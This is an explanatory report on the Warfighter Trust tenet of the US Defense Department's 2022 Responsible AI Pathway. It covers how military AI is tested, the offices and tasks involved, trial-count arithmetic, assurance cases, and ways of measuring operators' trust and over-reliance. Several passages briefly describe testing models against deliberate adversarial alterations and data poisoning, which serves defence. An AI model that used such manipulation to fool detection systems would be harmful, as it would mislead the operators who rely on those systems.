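# Warfighter trust and the testing of military AI under the US Defense Department's 2022 Responsible AI Pathway

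## What the warfighter-trust tenet orders, and from whom

The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway is a US Department of Defense (DoD) policy document. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed it in June 2022. It breaks DoD's general ethical principles for military AI into numbered tasks, called lines of effort, and assigns each to one or more named offices. The tasks fall under six tenets. The second is Warfighter Trust ("warfighter" is DoD's word for a service member with a combat role). Under this tenet, the people who have to use the AI should rely on a system only as far as testing, monitoring and their own training justify.

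In September 2025 the Federal Register printed *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), an executive order in which President Trump authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense. Under the order, statutory references to the Department of Defense remain controlling. Freking (2026), in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, reported that the House voted 216 to 212 in July 2026 for a bill that would put the new name into law. Congress's auditors were still writing "DOD" that October, and this report uses that abbreviation for both names.

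### From five principles to 64 tasks

In a blog post about the Pathway, the Department of Defense traced the effort to 2018, when Congress told it to develop "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI. That wording required policies and left their content to the department. DoD answered on February 21, 2020 with five AI Ethical Principles:

- **Responsible:** personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
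- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant people understand the technology well enough, and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to shut off a system that misbehaves.

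The fourth principle matters most for testing because it ties every test result to a defined use. If a unit starts picking targets with a system that passed its tests as a maintenance aid, those results don't support the new use.

Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memo of May 26, 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021). She applied them to AI of any scale, from autonomous systems to business software, and named the six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the "ecosystem" of allies, companies and universities, and the workforce. She also called for a Responsible AI Working Council, with members from the military departments, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's main offices, including the two that oversee testing. The council had 90 days to deliver a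 first version of the Pathway and 150 to deliver the final one.

That made the final version due in late October 2021. It came out in June 2022, about eight months late. Breaking Defense covered the release in *Pentagon's long-awaited 'Responsible AI' pathway highlights flexibility, 'trust'*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 64 lines of effort in the document. Ten of them belong to the warfighter-trust tenet, hereafter Tenet 2.

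### Testing, trust and trustworthiness

DoD calls this testing TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). Testers collect data on how a system performs, and evaluators judge what the data mean. Verification means checking whether the engineers built what the specification required, and validation means checking whether the result does what its users need. A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a program that finds vehicles in aerial photographs could meet a written requirement for 90 percent accuracy on a fixed set of pictures and still be useless to an analyst who has ten seconds per picture if the program takes thirty to answer.

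The Pentagon divides testing into two kinds, with different overseers. Developmental testing happens during design and engineering, to find faults while the developers can still fix them. For the vehicle finder, engineers would run the software on thousands of labeled photographs, see that it confuses trucks with sheds, and retrain it. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it helps those users do their mission. Ordinary analysts would use the vehicle finder on a live feed, at night, in bad weather, with a commander waiting. The software might score the same as it did in the laboratory while the analysts did worse than they had without it, perhaps because they stopped looking at the parts of the picture it left unmarked.

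GAO cites a real system of this general type, Maven, which DoD set up in 2017. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. As of February 2026, the department reported 378 AI use cases in all, so the testing problem is no longer limited to a few flagship projects.

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves to be relied on for a given use, while trust is a state of the user. If the vehicle finder catches 95 of 100 trucks in desert daylight and 60 of 100 in snow, an analyst who accepts its results in snow without checking trusts it too much. One who rechecks every desert picture by hand trusts it too little and loses the time it was meant to save. Better software would raise the detection rate in snow, but it wouldn't change either analyst's habits unless someone told them the rates for both conditions. Calibrated trust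 matches the system's trustworthiness in the situation at hand, and reaching it takes work on both the system and its users.

### The wording of the tenet

The Pathway, which the Department of Defense (2022) published under Hicks's signature, repeats Tenet 2 word for word from the 2021 memo. Under the tenet, DoD is to ensure warfighter trust through education and training, and through a TEVV framework that integrates "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". The result should be AI that is both "trusted and trustworthy".

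The Pathway treats testing as something that continues after a system enters use. Real-time monitoring means checking performance while the system is in use, since conditions in the field can drift away from the data its developers trained it on. An algorithm confidence metric is a number that the software attaches to its own output, such as 0.9 for "this is a truck". The number helps only if it matches how often the software is right, so about nine in ten of the objects that get a 0.9 should turn out to be trucks. User feedback covers problems that neither of these will catch, such as alerts that arrive too late to act on.

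The goal under that statement is for operators to reach a standard level of familiarity and proficiency with the technology so that they have "justified confidence" in it. Confidence is justified when there is evidence about this system in this use and the operator knows what the evidence shows. A demonstration or a good sales pitch can produce confidence without meeting those conditions. In the accompanying text, the council assigned part of this task to TEVV, which should let testers watch for poor performance, unintended behavior and failure modes both before fielding and during operation.

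There is some tension in the tenet between speeding adoption and giving users an accurate sense of what to trust. The council presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption because, as GAO's auditors summarize it, trust overcomes hesitancy. But a good test program will sometimes show that users were right to hesitate about a system. Justified confidence in that system is low confidence, and the result should be slower adoption or none. The drafters seem to have recognized this, since the passages that Breaking Defense quoted in 2022 refer to "appropriate levels of trust" and to understanding an AI system's limitations as well as its capabilities. An office that measured its success by how much soldiers trust AI would misread the goal, although the tenet's opening words, "ensure warfighter trust," give that reading some support.

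### The offices and their tasks

Five sets of offices do most of the work.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) is DoD's lead for AI. The officer's organization, also called CDAO, succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which coordinated the 2021 effort. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing independently of the programs under test. Within the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (OUSD(R&E)), an office for Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments handles developmental testing, and the Test Resource Management Center manages the ranges, laboratories and instruments that testers use. Each service has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which plans and runs the trials with soldiers, sailors, aircrew or marines.

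Tenet 2 has ten tasks in two groups. The first seven (2.1.1 to 2.1.7) aim at a "robust TEVV ecosystem" and its infrastructure. The other three are numbered 2.2.1 to 2.2.3. The table lists the first two tasks, which require the test framework and the test tools, and six governance tasks from Tenet 1 that relate to testing and users' trust.

| Task | What the office must do | Lead office | Coordinating offices | Date in the text |
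|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Develop a TEVV framework for the whole life of an AI capability | CDAO | OUSD(R&E), DOT&E | None |
| 2.1.2 | Develop or acquire test tools for AI developers and testers | CDAO | OUSD(R&E), DOT&E | None |
| 1.1.1 | Fully staff the CDAO's Responsible AI office | CDAO | None | None |
| 1.1.5 | Put enough experts in the bodies that oversee AI | Several, including DOT&E, the developmental test office and the DoD Inspector General | None | None |
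| 1.1.6 | Find ways for users and developers to report ethical concerns | Components' Responsible AI leads | None | None |
| 1.2.1 | Report good use cases, failure modes and ways to reduce risk | Components' Responsible AI leads | None | At least yearly |
| 1.2.3 | Report barriers, including gaps in infrastructure | Components' Responsible AI leads | None | Within six months, then yearly |
| 1.3.2 | Put Responsible AI, including training and monitoring after deployment, into planning guidance for resources | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | None | None |

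Task 2.1.1, the tenet's central task, requires a framework that explains how testing fits into every stage of an AI capability's life, how testing can continue after fielding, and what testers must document and report. The framework must also show where AI testing overlaps with DoD's existing tests of whether a system is effective, suitable, secure and safe, so that programs don't duplicate tests.

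The hardest part of 2.1.1 is turning the ethical principles into "testable conjectures" for common technologies, missions and uses. As an illustration, a tester can't check whether a drone is "governable" in general, but can check whether an operator who sees it leave its assigned area can stop it within five seconds, in 99 of 100 attempts, with the radio link degraded. Similarly, "equitable" might become a claim that a medical triage tool misses serious injuries no more often in women than in men. The difficulty is in choosing thresholds such as the five seconds and the 99 attempts, because the principles don't specify any. The CDAO and the test offices took up this work in later guidance.

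Task 2.1.2 is more concrete, requiring the toolkit to include practical guidance for program managers and testers, a library of metrics for AI systems (including metrics for trustworthiness), and templates for test plans and for a Test and Evaluation Master Plan, the document that sets out all of a program's testing. The CDAO must make the toolkit widely available to DoD users and draw on commercial products and research from industry and universities.

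The CDAO leads both tasks, which is questionable because it is also responsible for getting AI adopted across the department. The official who wants systems in the field therefore leads the writing of the framework others will use to test them. DOT&E, which is independent of the programs, has a coordinating role. A decent argument for this arrangement is that the department's AI expertise in 2022 was largely in the CDAO, and a framework written by people who don't understand the technology would help nobody. DOT&E also keeps its own authority over operational testing whatever the framework contains. Still, the arrangement depends heavily on how hard the coordinating offices press their views. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so DOT&E is the only one of the three offices outside that chain of command.

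### Department policy, without dates or money

The Pathway is an internal instruction. The Deputy Secretary can direct the department's components (the military departments, defense agencies and other parts of DoD) to carry out its tasks, and can also change or drop those tasks. Congress did not enact the Pathway, and it gives no company, soldier or member of the public a right enforceable in court.

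The instruction is also loose. The council wrote that "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements" would fail because needs vary with a technology's maturity and the setting in which it is used. The tasks under Tenet 2 have no dates, and the lead offices set their own. A few tasks under Tenet 1 have deadlines, and Breaking Defense reported in 2022 that estimated timeframes accompanied the lines of effort. The tenet also comes with no money. GAO notes that the components must identify the resources, staff and expertise for the tasks they receive. A service that wants to monitor a fielded model properly has to pay for it with funds it could spend on something else.

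The Pathway requires progress reports instead of setting deadlines. Each member organization of the working council must name or hire a Responsible AI lead, who reports progress and obstacles to the council and, when necessary, through the CDAO's governing council to the Deputy Secretary. The CDAO must also develop metrics for progress on individual tasks. This depends on having people to read the reports, and the CDAO's Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

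The difference between policy and statute began to matter in practice on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. In that memo the Department of War (2026) listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and hiring rules. It created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official news story, Hegseth also redefines responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs securely and within the law. That definition excludes the equitable principle of 2020, and Hegseth said so.

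The memo does not name the Pathway, and in October 2026 GAO still described the Pathway as the source of the CDAO's and the components' duties on Responsible AI. Tenet 2 therefore still applies, but its authority is weaker than before. Congress created DOT&E in 1983, and the board cannot waive the duties Congress gave that office, but this protection does not cover the framework that Tenet 2 asks DOT&E to help write.

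## How AI is to be tested before it is fielded

Testers understand the physics of a missile, so they can learn a lot from a few shots. If it hits the target from 10 kilometers and from 30, an engineer with a good flight model can predict what it will do at 20. The Air Force built its test infrastructure around physical weapons like this. A National Academies study, reported by Federal News Network, found that the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as it tests its other weapons. The study described the problem as common across federal agencies.

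The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI programs that follow human-written rules, such as expert systems and spelling checkers, as "just software" that standard methods can handle. Machine-learning models are harder to test. To teach a model to tell a truck from a shed, developers show it many examples and correct its wrong answers until the answers improve, rather than writing a procedure for it to follow. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a tester can't tell what any one of them does by looking at it.

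The method used to test missiles fails for AI models in several ways. Testers can't list every image a vehicle-detection model might encounter, because light, angle, season, camouflage and dirt on the lens can all vary at once. Nor can they safely infer how the model will perform between test points, because a small change in the input can flip the output. Performance depends on the training data too, so a model that saw little snow in training may do badly in snow, and inspecting the code would not reveal this. Developers also change these models often, so a test report covers only the version tested.

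*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a journal for test professionals, argues that many methods from AI research are inadequate for defense programs because one organization develops a system and a separate government organization tests it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose, as an illustration, that a program must show with 95 percent confidence that its vehicle finder fails on fewer than 1 percent of pictures. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the software would get any one picture right with probability 0.99, and *n* independent pictures in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a model this bad would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean run:

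0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure (0.99^299 is about 0.0495), or 473 trials in total if the software fails once.

The 299 pictures support a claim only about the mix of conditions they came from. If they are spread evenly over ten operating conditions, each condition gets about 30, and 30 clean trials in snow only rule out a failure rate in snow above roughly 9.5 percent. Making the 1 percent claim separately for each of the ten conditions takes 2,990 clean trials, and each claim still carries its own 5 percent risk of error. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence in all ten claims together can divide the 5 percent among them, which raises the requirement to 528 clean trials per condition, or 5,280 overall.

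All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Frames from one flight over one road are not, so 300 of them are closer to one trial than to 300.

Then the developers retrain the model to fix its weakness in snow. The new version may do better in snow but worse at dusk, and the 2,990 results came from a model that is no longer in the product. Rerunning stored photographs through the new version is cheap, but repeating flights with real analysts is expensive, so it makes sense to catch as many problems as possible in cheap tests and save the expensive ones for questions that can't be answered otherwise.

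### Data, model, system, mission

The CDAO's test guidance follows that order. In May 2024, the office announced test and evaluation frameworks covering AI models, integration into larger systems, human systems integration (how well the system and its users work together) and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). These frameworks are the most direct public answer to task 2.1.1 and to much of 2.1.2. The CDAO's briefing slides from that February, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), define each framework and list the software tools for the early steps.

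Testers start with the data. The vehicle finder discussed earlier detects 95 percent of vehicles in the desert and 60 percent in snow. On a test set with nine desert pictures for every snowy one, it scores 91.5 percent and meets a 90 percent requirement. On an even split, the same model scores 77.5 percent and fails. Testers therefore need to know whether the test set resembles the mission. They also need to know whether its labels are right and whether the developers kept it separate from the training set. The CDAO's list includes a library that measures how similar, complex or out of date datasets are. It also includes RealLabel, which uses a model's outputs to find likely labeling errors, and Terminus, which splits data into training, validation and test sets without skewing the subgroups. The office's testers concluded from experience that a team splitting its data "will almost certainly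 get it wrong the first time" and should save some data for later.

Testers next evaluate the model by itself. For a classifier, the developmental test office's guidebook illustrates performance with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's output with what was actually there. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image tiles contain a truck, and the model marks 110 tiles, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90 percent, the share of truck tiles it found, and its precision is 82 percent, the share of its marks that were correct. Its overall accuracy is 97 percent, but a model that never marked anything would still be 90 percent accurate. Which of these numbers matters depends on the mission, since a commander choosing a target cannot tolerate the false alarms that an analyst searching for a missile launcher can.

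Testers use altered images as well as clean ones, because a good score on clean images isn't enough. The CDAO's tools include the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which simulates realistic sensor effects, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which makes deliberate alterations that an enemy might use to fool a model. Another tool produces heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the result. If the heat map for "truck" highlights the road instead of the vehicle, the model is relying on the road to identify trucks and will probably miss those parked in a field.

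A model that does well on a laboratory server can still fail inside the product. An aircraft's camera may produce more heavily compressed images than those in the test set, or the onboard computer may run the model too slowly to be useful. System integration testing covers the model's reliability, functionality, interoperability, compatibility and security once engineers have put it into the larger system.

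Operational testing comes last, and the CDAO's definition of it also calls for realistic adversaries. Alongside it, testers use the human systems framework to evaluate whether the system helps people observe and make sense of their surroundings, decide, and carry out the mission. The CDAO's testers found that generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, makes it even more important to evaluate the person and the software as a unit. For example, a drafting tool's value depends on what its user asks for and whether the user notices the mistakes. Since December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has also set binding procedures for operational testers.

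The CDAO meant its guidance to give testers without machine-learning expertise roughly an 80 to 90 percent solution. Each program still has to choose its own metrics, pass marks and operating conditions, and the slides tell programs to expect their first metrics to be wrong. The slides also list "how much test is enough?" as a question that AI makes harder, but they don't answer it. Leaving these choices to programs is mostly reasonable, since no central office could set one failure rate for both a maintenance aid and a targeting aid. But it gives a program office that is behind schedule some influence over the pass mark for its own product. Raising the failure-rate limit in the earlier illustration from 1 percent to 5 percent cuts the number of failure-free trials required from 299 to 59.

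### What the 2025 guidebook adds

The developmental test office published its guidebook for government test teams in February 2025. The guidebook summarizes the CDAO's frameworks and shares much of their content, but it gives more guidance on the work testers should do before there is a finished model to score.

The office wants testers involved from the start of development. Testers who join at the end get a model trained on data that someone else chose and that they may have no right to see. An early tester can point out that the planned dataset has no snow in it while collecting some is still cheap. This only works if the contract gives the government access, and the guidebook has a section on contracting for reasons like this. Early involvement would also narrow the gap between developer and tester that the journal article criticized, though the two would remain separate organizations.

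Testers should also challenge requirements that are impractical to test. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes a requirement that could be tested in principle from one that a workable test program can support. "Fewer than one failure in a million pictures" is clear, but by the arithmetic above, testing it would take about three million trials without a failure. A program that writes this requirement into a contract either commits itself to a test it will never run or invites someone to sign off on the requirement without it.

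The guidebook suggests formal methods as one way to avoid running so many trials. These are mathematical techniques for proving that a property holds for every input in a defined set, whereas testing only samples the set. An engineer might prove that changing the brightness of a particular picture of a truck by up to 5 percent will never make the model relabel it. The proof covers nothing outside the set, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "every picture of a truck". The office presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing, which seems about right.

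Test results should also change how units plan to use a system. Very poor results in snow can lead developers to collect more data, but they can also lead to a rule that analysts check every snowy picture by hand. The guidebook calls such a plan the concept of employment. It recommends that testers feed results into the plan while it is still in draft, including results on calibrated trust and on how people and machines work together.

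These recommendations are part of a wider change that the office calls developmental testing "as a continuum". Programs traditionally ran tests as a series of separate events. The office wants them to collect evidence continuously, from the earliest design work until after fielding. It is hard to see an alternative for a model that changes every few weeks, but this approach requires a program to keep paying testers after the main test is over.

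The guidebook acknowledges a large gap, leaving generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning (training by reward over a sequence of choices) to later releases. Two months before the guidebook came out, the CDAO had launched a version of its Responsible AI toolkit for generative AI, as *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced. That toolkit supports a memo on managing risk, but it does not replace a test method for systems whose possible outputs are as hard to list as their inputs.

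### From test results to an argued claim

By the end of this process, a program has accuracy tables, a cybersecurity report, a safety analysis and notes from user trials. Someone then has to decide from these results whether the system is fit for use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make that decision. Most of the team worked at the CDAO, with one member each from the research organizations MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

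The method borrows the assurance case from safety engineering. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. For any AI system, the top claim is that the system will do what it is meant to do, within its defined scope and for as long as it is in service, without introducing unacceptable risks. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For a tool that helps analysts find vehicles, the smaller claims might be that it misses fewer than 5 percent of trucks in desert daylight, that an enemy can't hide a truck from it with a painted pattern, and that analysts find more vehicles with the tool than without it.

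The process has three phases. In the first, the developer documents the mission, the system, its scope and its foreseeable misuse, writes the claims, and settles what evidence will count and who will review it. In the second, testers assess the system, developers fix the problems found, and testers check the fixes. This repeats until the responsible people have enough evidence to accept the top claim. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in use. Assurance then depends on the system staying within its scope, and the developer must reassess at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Retraining the model therefore requires a reassessment, during which the program can consider which of its 2,990 old results still count.

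The best reason to use a single argument is that separate reviews can each pass a system that is unsafe as a whole. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose cybersecurity testers look only for familiar software vulnerabilities, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group asks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. A single argument has to include a claim about that hazard, and a reviewer can see that no evidence supports it. Kapusta and colleagues also expect the method to save time, because one body of evidence can serve several approving offices. That is plausible, but they report no trial on a real program and write that practical use will need more detail.

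The claim covers only the system's defined scope, so a developer whose system performs poorly in snow can exclude snow from the scope and keep the claim true. This is honest if the analysts know about the limit and stay within it, but dangerous if the unit deploys in snow. The framework also sets no acceptable level of performance or risk. The developer sets the criteria by which others will express their confidence, and the process assigns no specific roles, so it does not by itself guarantee an independent reviewer. An assurance case makes weak evidence easier to spot, but someone without a stake in the result still has to examine it.

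### Ranges, tools, research and security

The frameworks assume that testers have a place to test and the tools to do it. Task 2.1.3 calls for a shared test range and a repository of tools. DOT&E looked into the ranges in 2023, in connection with an AI workshop it led. Its August 2023 report found that no range was ready to test full AI or autonomous systems realistically, according to *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024). Testers turned to portable kits that they could take to existing sites.

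A report on demand and gaps in AI testing, which the CDAO slides quote, found "widespread interest" among programs in department-wide infrastructure, even though they were already paying for local tools.

At least part of the tool repository exists. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) supplies the programs described above for checking data and attacking models. A companion platform called RAVEN provides a computing setup for teams that don't have one. By February 2024, people with a military, government or federally funded research center address could sign up and use the tools. But the CDAO limited JATIC to testing models, starting with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. JATIC's scope did not cover the lack of tools for "operationally-realistic conditions", which the CDAO had listed as a key problem.

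No public record shows that DoD has opened a shared range for AI. In its fiscal 2025 report, *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E was still asking for more open-air range space and better connections between sites. In its text for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs under the Test Resource Management Center. The proposal suggests that lawmakers did not think 2.1.3 had settled the matter.

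It is hard to tell from the budget what DoD spent. The Pentagon comptroller publishes the total for operational testing. HigherGov, a budget-tracking site, summarizes the CDAO's main programs in *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* and *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, and MeriTalk reported on a small program at Cyber Command.

| Budget line | Fiscal year | $ million | Source |
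|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense | 2025 | 348.7 | Pentagon comptroller |
| Same | 2026, as requested | 318.1, plus 98.0 from a separate reconciliation bill | Pentagon comptroller |
| Same | 2026, as listed a year later | 336.1 | Pentagon comptroller |
| Same | 2027, as requested | 112.4 | Pentagon comptroller |
| CDAO demonstration and validation | 2025, as requested | 371.8 | HigherGov |
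| Alpha-1 (shared AI tools and prototypes) | 2026, as requested | 582.6 | HigherGov |
| Cyber Command, AI for Cyberspace Operations | 2026, as requested | 5.0 | MeriTalk |

Only the Cyber Command line is specifically for trying out AI, and it also funds infrastructure and data standards. The two CDAO totals cover far more than testing. The operational testing account covers every kind of weapon, so it can't be used to work out what DoD spends on testing AI. The account's fiscal 2027 request is a third of the 2026 figure, while the department's total for research, development and testing rises from $210 billion to $344 billion. Unless the money has moved to another line, DoD will have much less money for independent testing even though it will have much more to test.

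Task 2.1.6 asks for research into test methods, and DoD has paid for some. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) studied a test harness, which is software that feeds inputs to a model and records its outputs. It concluded that harnesses for whole AI systems need more research, because such systems interact with users and with other AI that may itself be changing. Generative AI also needs new metrics and datasets, and a way to weigh results across tasks whose goals conflict. A companion project, the Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), ran three workshops on a concept for testing the services' capabilities together. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the CDAO had hired the company Scale AI for a year to produce a way of testing large language models,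 with evaluation sets for military tasks such as organizing the findings of after-action reports. These projects address the right questions, but no public record ties them together as a single research program with its own budget.

Task 2.1.7, on security guidance, has the least public documentation, and no public record links a finished guide to it. Programs have tools for attacking their own models, and Kapusta and colleagues call for rigorous testing against inputs designed to fool a model in use and against data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the model's training data. A program can already test whether a painted pattern fools its vehicle-detection model, but the assurance framework leaves the program to decide how many such failures are acceptable.

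## Measuring trust and watching performance in use

Tests of the software alone can't show whether analysts will find more vehicles with the vehicle finder than without it. A tool that is usually right helps people who can tell, at least roughly, when it is wrong, but it can make others perform worse.

Poorly calibrated trust can lead to over-reliance, where users act on outputs they should have checked or rejected, or to under-reliance, where they reject or redo outputs they should have accepted.

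The vocabulary is less settled than those definitions suggest. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) cites more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology. (Razin worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves DoD, and Alexander at DOT&E.) The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook uses "automation bias" to mean over-trust in its chapter on how units employ AI, but its glossary applies the term to a consistent error in either direction. Two test teams could therefore both follow the guidebook and measure different things as automation bias.

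### Confidence scores, stated trust and reliance

Suppose a program gives an operator 100 yes-or-no recommendations on whether a vehicle is military, and 80 are right. The operator accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and overrules the rest. Because the question has only two answers, overruling a wrong recommendation produces a correct decision. The operator therefore makes 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions, four more than the software would alone.

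A colleague who accepts everything gets 80. On a questionnaire this colleague reports more trust in the program, and makes worse decisions with it.

| Operator | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 88 at random (average) | 70.4 of 80 | 17.6 of 20 | 72.8 |

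The last row shows why a count of acceptances isn't enough either. The selective operator and the random one both follow the program 88 times in 100, but their numbers of correct decisions differ by about 11. The number correct is 80, plus the wrong recommendations overruled, minus the right ones overruled, so an operator improves on the program only by overruling more wrong recommendations than right ones.

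The software's confidence score is different from every quantity in the table. Suppose the vehicle finder marks 100 pictures "truck", each with 90 percent confidence, and only 70 of them show trucks. An analyst who trusts the score expects 10 mistakes and gets 30. If the unit checks by hand only pictures scored below 85 percent, all 30 mistakes go unchecked. Engineers can often correct such a score by comparing it with labeled pictures and rescaling it, which here would lower it to 70 percent. The model would be no better at recognizing trucks, but under the same rule an analyst would now check all 100 pictures.

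### How testers measure trust, and what each method misses

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published trust surveys, which vary widely in how well they have been validated. Some produce a single score for trust in the system. Others measure parts of trust separately, such as whether the user thinks the system is competent, will follow the rules the user cares about, and supports the user's goal. Short surveys are better for interrupting a task, and long ones for before and after it, but too many questions of either kind tire people and make their answers less reliable. A more fundamental limitation is that surveys capture only what people know about their own attitudes, which is why a survey would rank the two operators in the illustration above in the wrong order.

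Testers can instead log whether users accept, overrule or recheck the system's output, or switch the system off. This comes closer to what matters, but the log doesn't record why a user accepted an output. A system that displays too much explanation can overload operators so much that they follow it because they have no capacity to do anything else. Razin and Alexander also cite experiments in which people under stress followed robots they did not trust. Both cases look like trust in a log. Physiological measures might eventually help distinguish them from trust, though the methods are still under development. Razin and Alexander recommend combining methods, which seems right because a gap between what people report and what they do is worth knowing about.

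Team performance is the measure closest to the mission. Measuring it requires comparing the team with the operator working alone, a step that is easy to leave out. If the selective operator gets 86 decisions right without the software and 84 with it, the software has made performance worse, however well calibrated the operator's trust may look.

The Department of Defense test office warns in its guidebook that outcomes alone are not enough to judge a human-machine team, because tests cover too few of the conditions the team will meet. Testers also need to know whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons, so they have to record what information each member had and where attention went. The office proposes looking at how people and machines assess the situation, how they hand tasks to each other, and whether they have the resources to keep working under stress, but it describes the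 metrics for this as incomplete.

Timing affects all of these methods. Trust changes with experience, so a two-day trial mostly measures first impressions. According to research that Razin and Alexander cite, users can't establish trust in a system that performs below a threshold between 70 and 85 percent, depending on the task. Once established, trust can survive behavior that ought to destroy it. It can also collapse after one serious failure, and the distrust can spread to functions that still work. A tester who sees a crew only in its first week could easily recommend the wrong training.

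### Over-reliance in an experiment and in combat

Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could follow or ignore the advice of a decision aid.

People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly toward rejecting its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which leveled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

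If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could move them from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much. That is a concern for a tenet that depends on training, but the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Its participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so it is better evidence about recruits than about an experienced air defense crew.

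The Patriot missile system is a more relevant case for trained crews, although the evidence is historical rather than experimental. Razin and Alexander recount that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army tested Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that campaign. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people.

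In both engagements, the operators had the time and means to examine the tracks, see that the targets were not missiles, and either hold fire or destroy the interceptors in flight. Razin and Alexander attribute the failure to training that taught crews to trust the system instead of questioning unusual reports. They also acknowledge many contributing causes, any one of which might have been decisive, so the effect of over-trust alone can't be determined from this case. The case does show that success at one task can be poor evidence about another, because the crews could learn little from nine intercepted missiles about whether Patriot would mistake an aircraft for a missile.

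### The framework, the manual and the off switch

Several Tenet 2 tasks are meant to prevent this kind of failure. In task 2.1.5, the Department of Defense tells the CDAO to regularly update its human systems integration framework based on user feedback, and to explain how and when programs should use it. The CDAO is to coordinate with a joint steering committee on human systems integration.

In the Department of Defense guidebook's summary, the framework covers 13 concepts, each with something for testers to do. For "boundary awareness", testers check what users know about the system's limits. For "trust and reliance", they measure trust across operating conditions and compare it with performance in each. For the vehicle finder, they would need separate results for desert and snow. An analyst who accepts 90 percent of its outputs in both is relying on it too much or too little in at least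 one, even if the average looks reasonable.

Under the framework, testers should assess training quality with representative service members rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. A contractor's best operators already know the tool's quirks, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the training works.

The CDAO notes that the framework needs new survey scales for several concepts. It found no ready-made measures for the effect of the AI's explanations or for emergent behavior, which testers can't readily predict from a system's parts.

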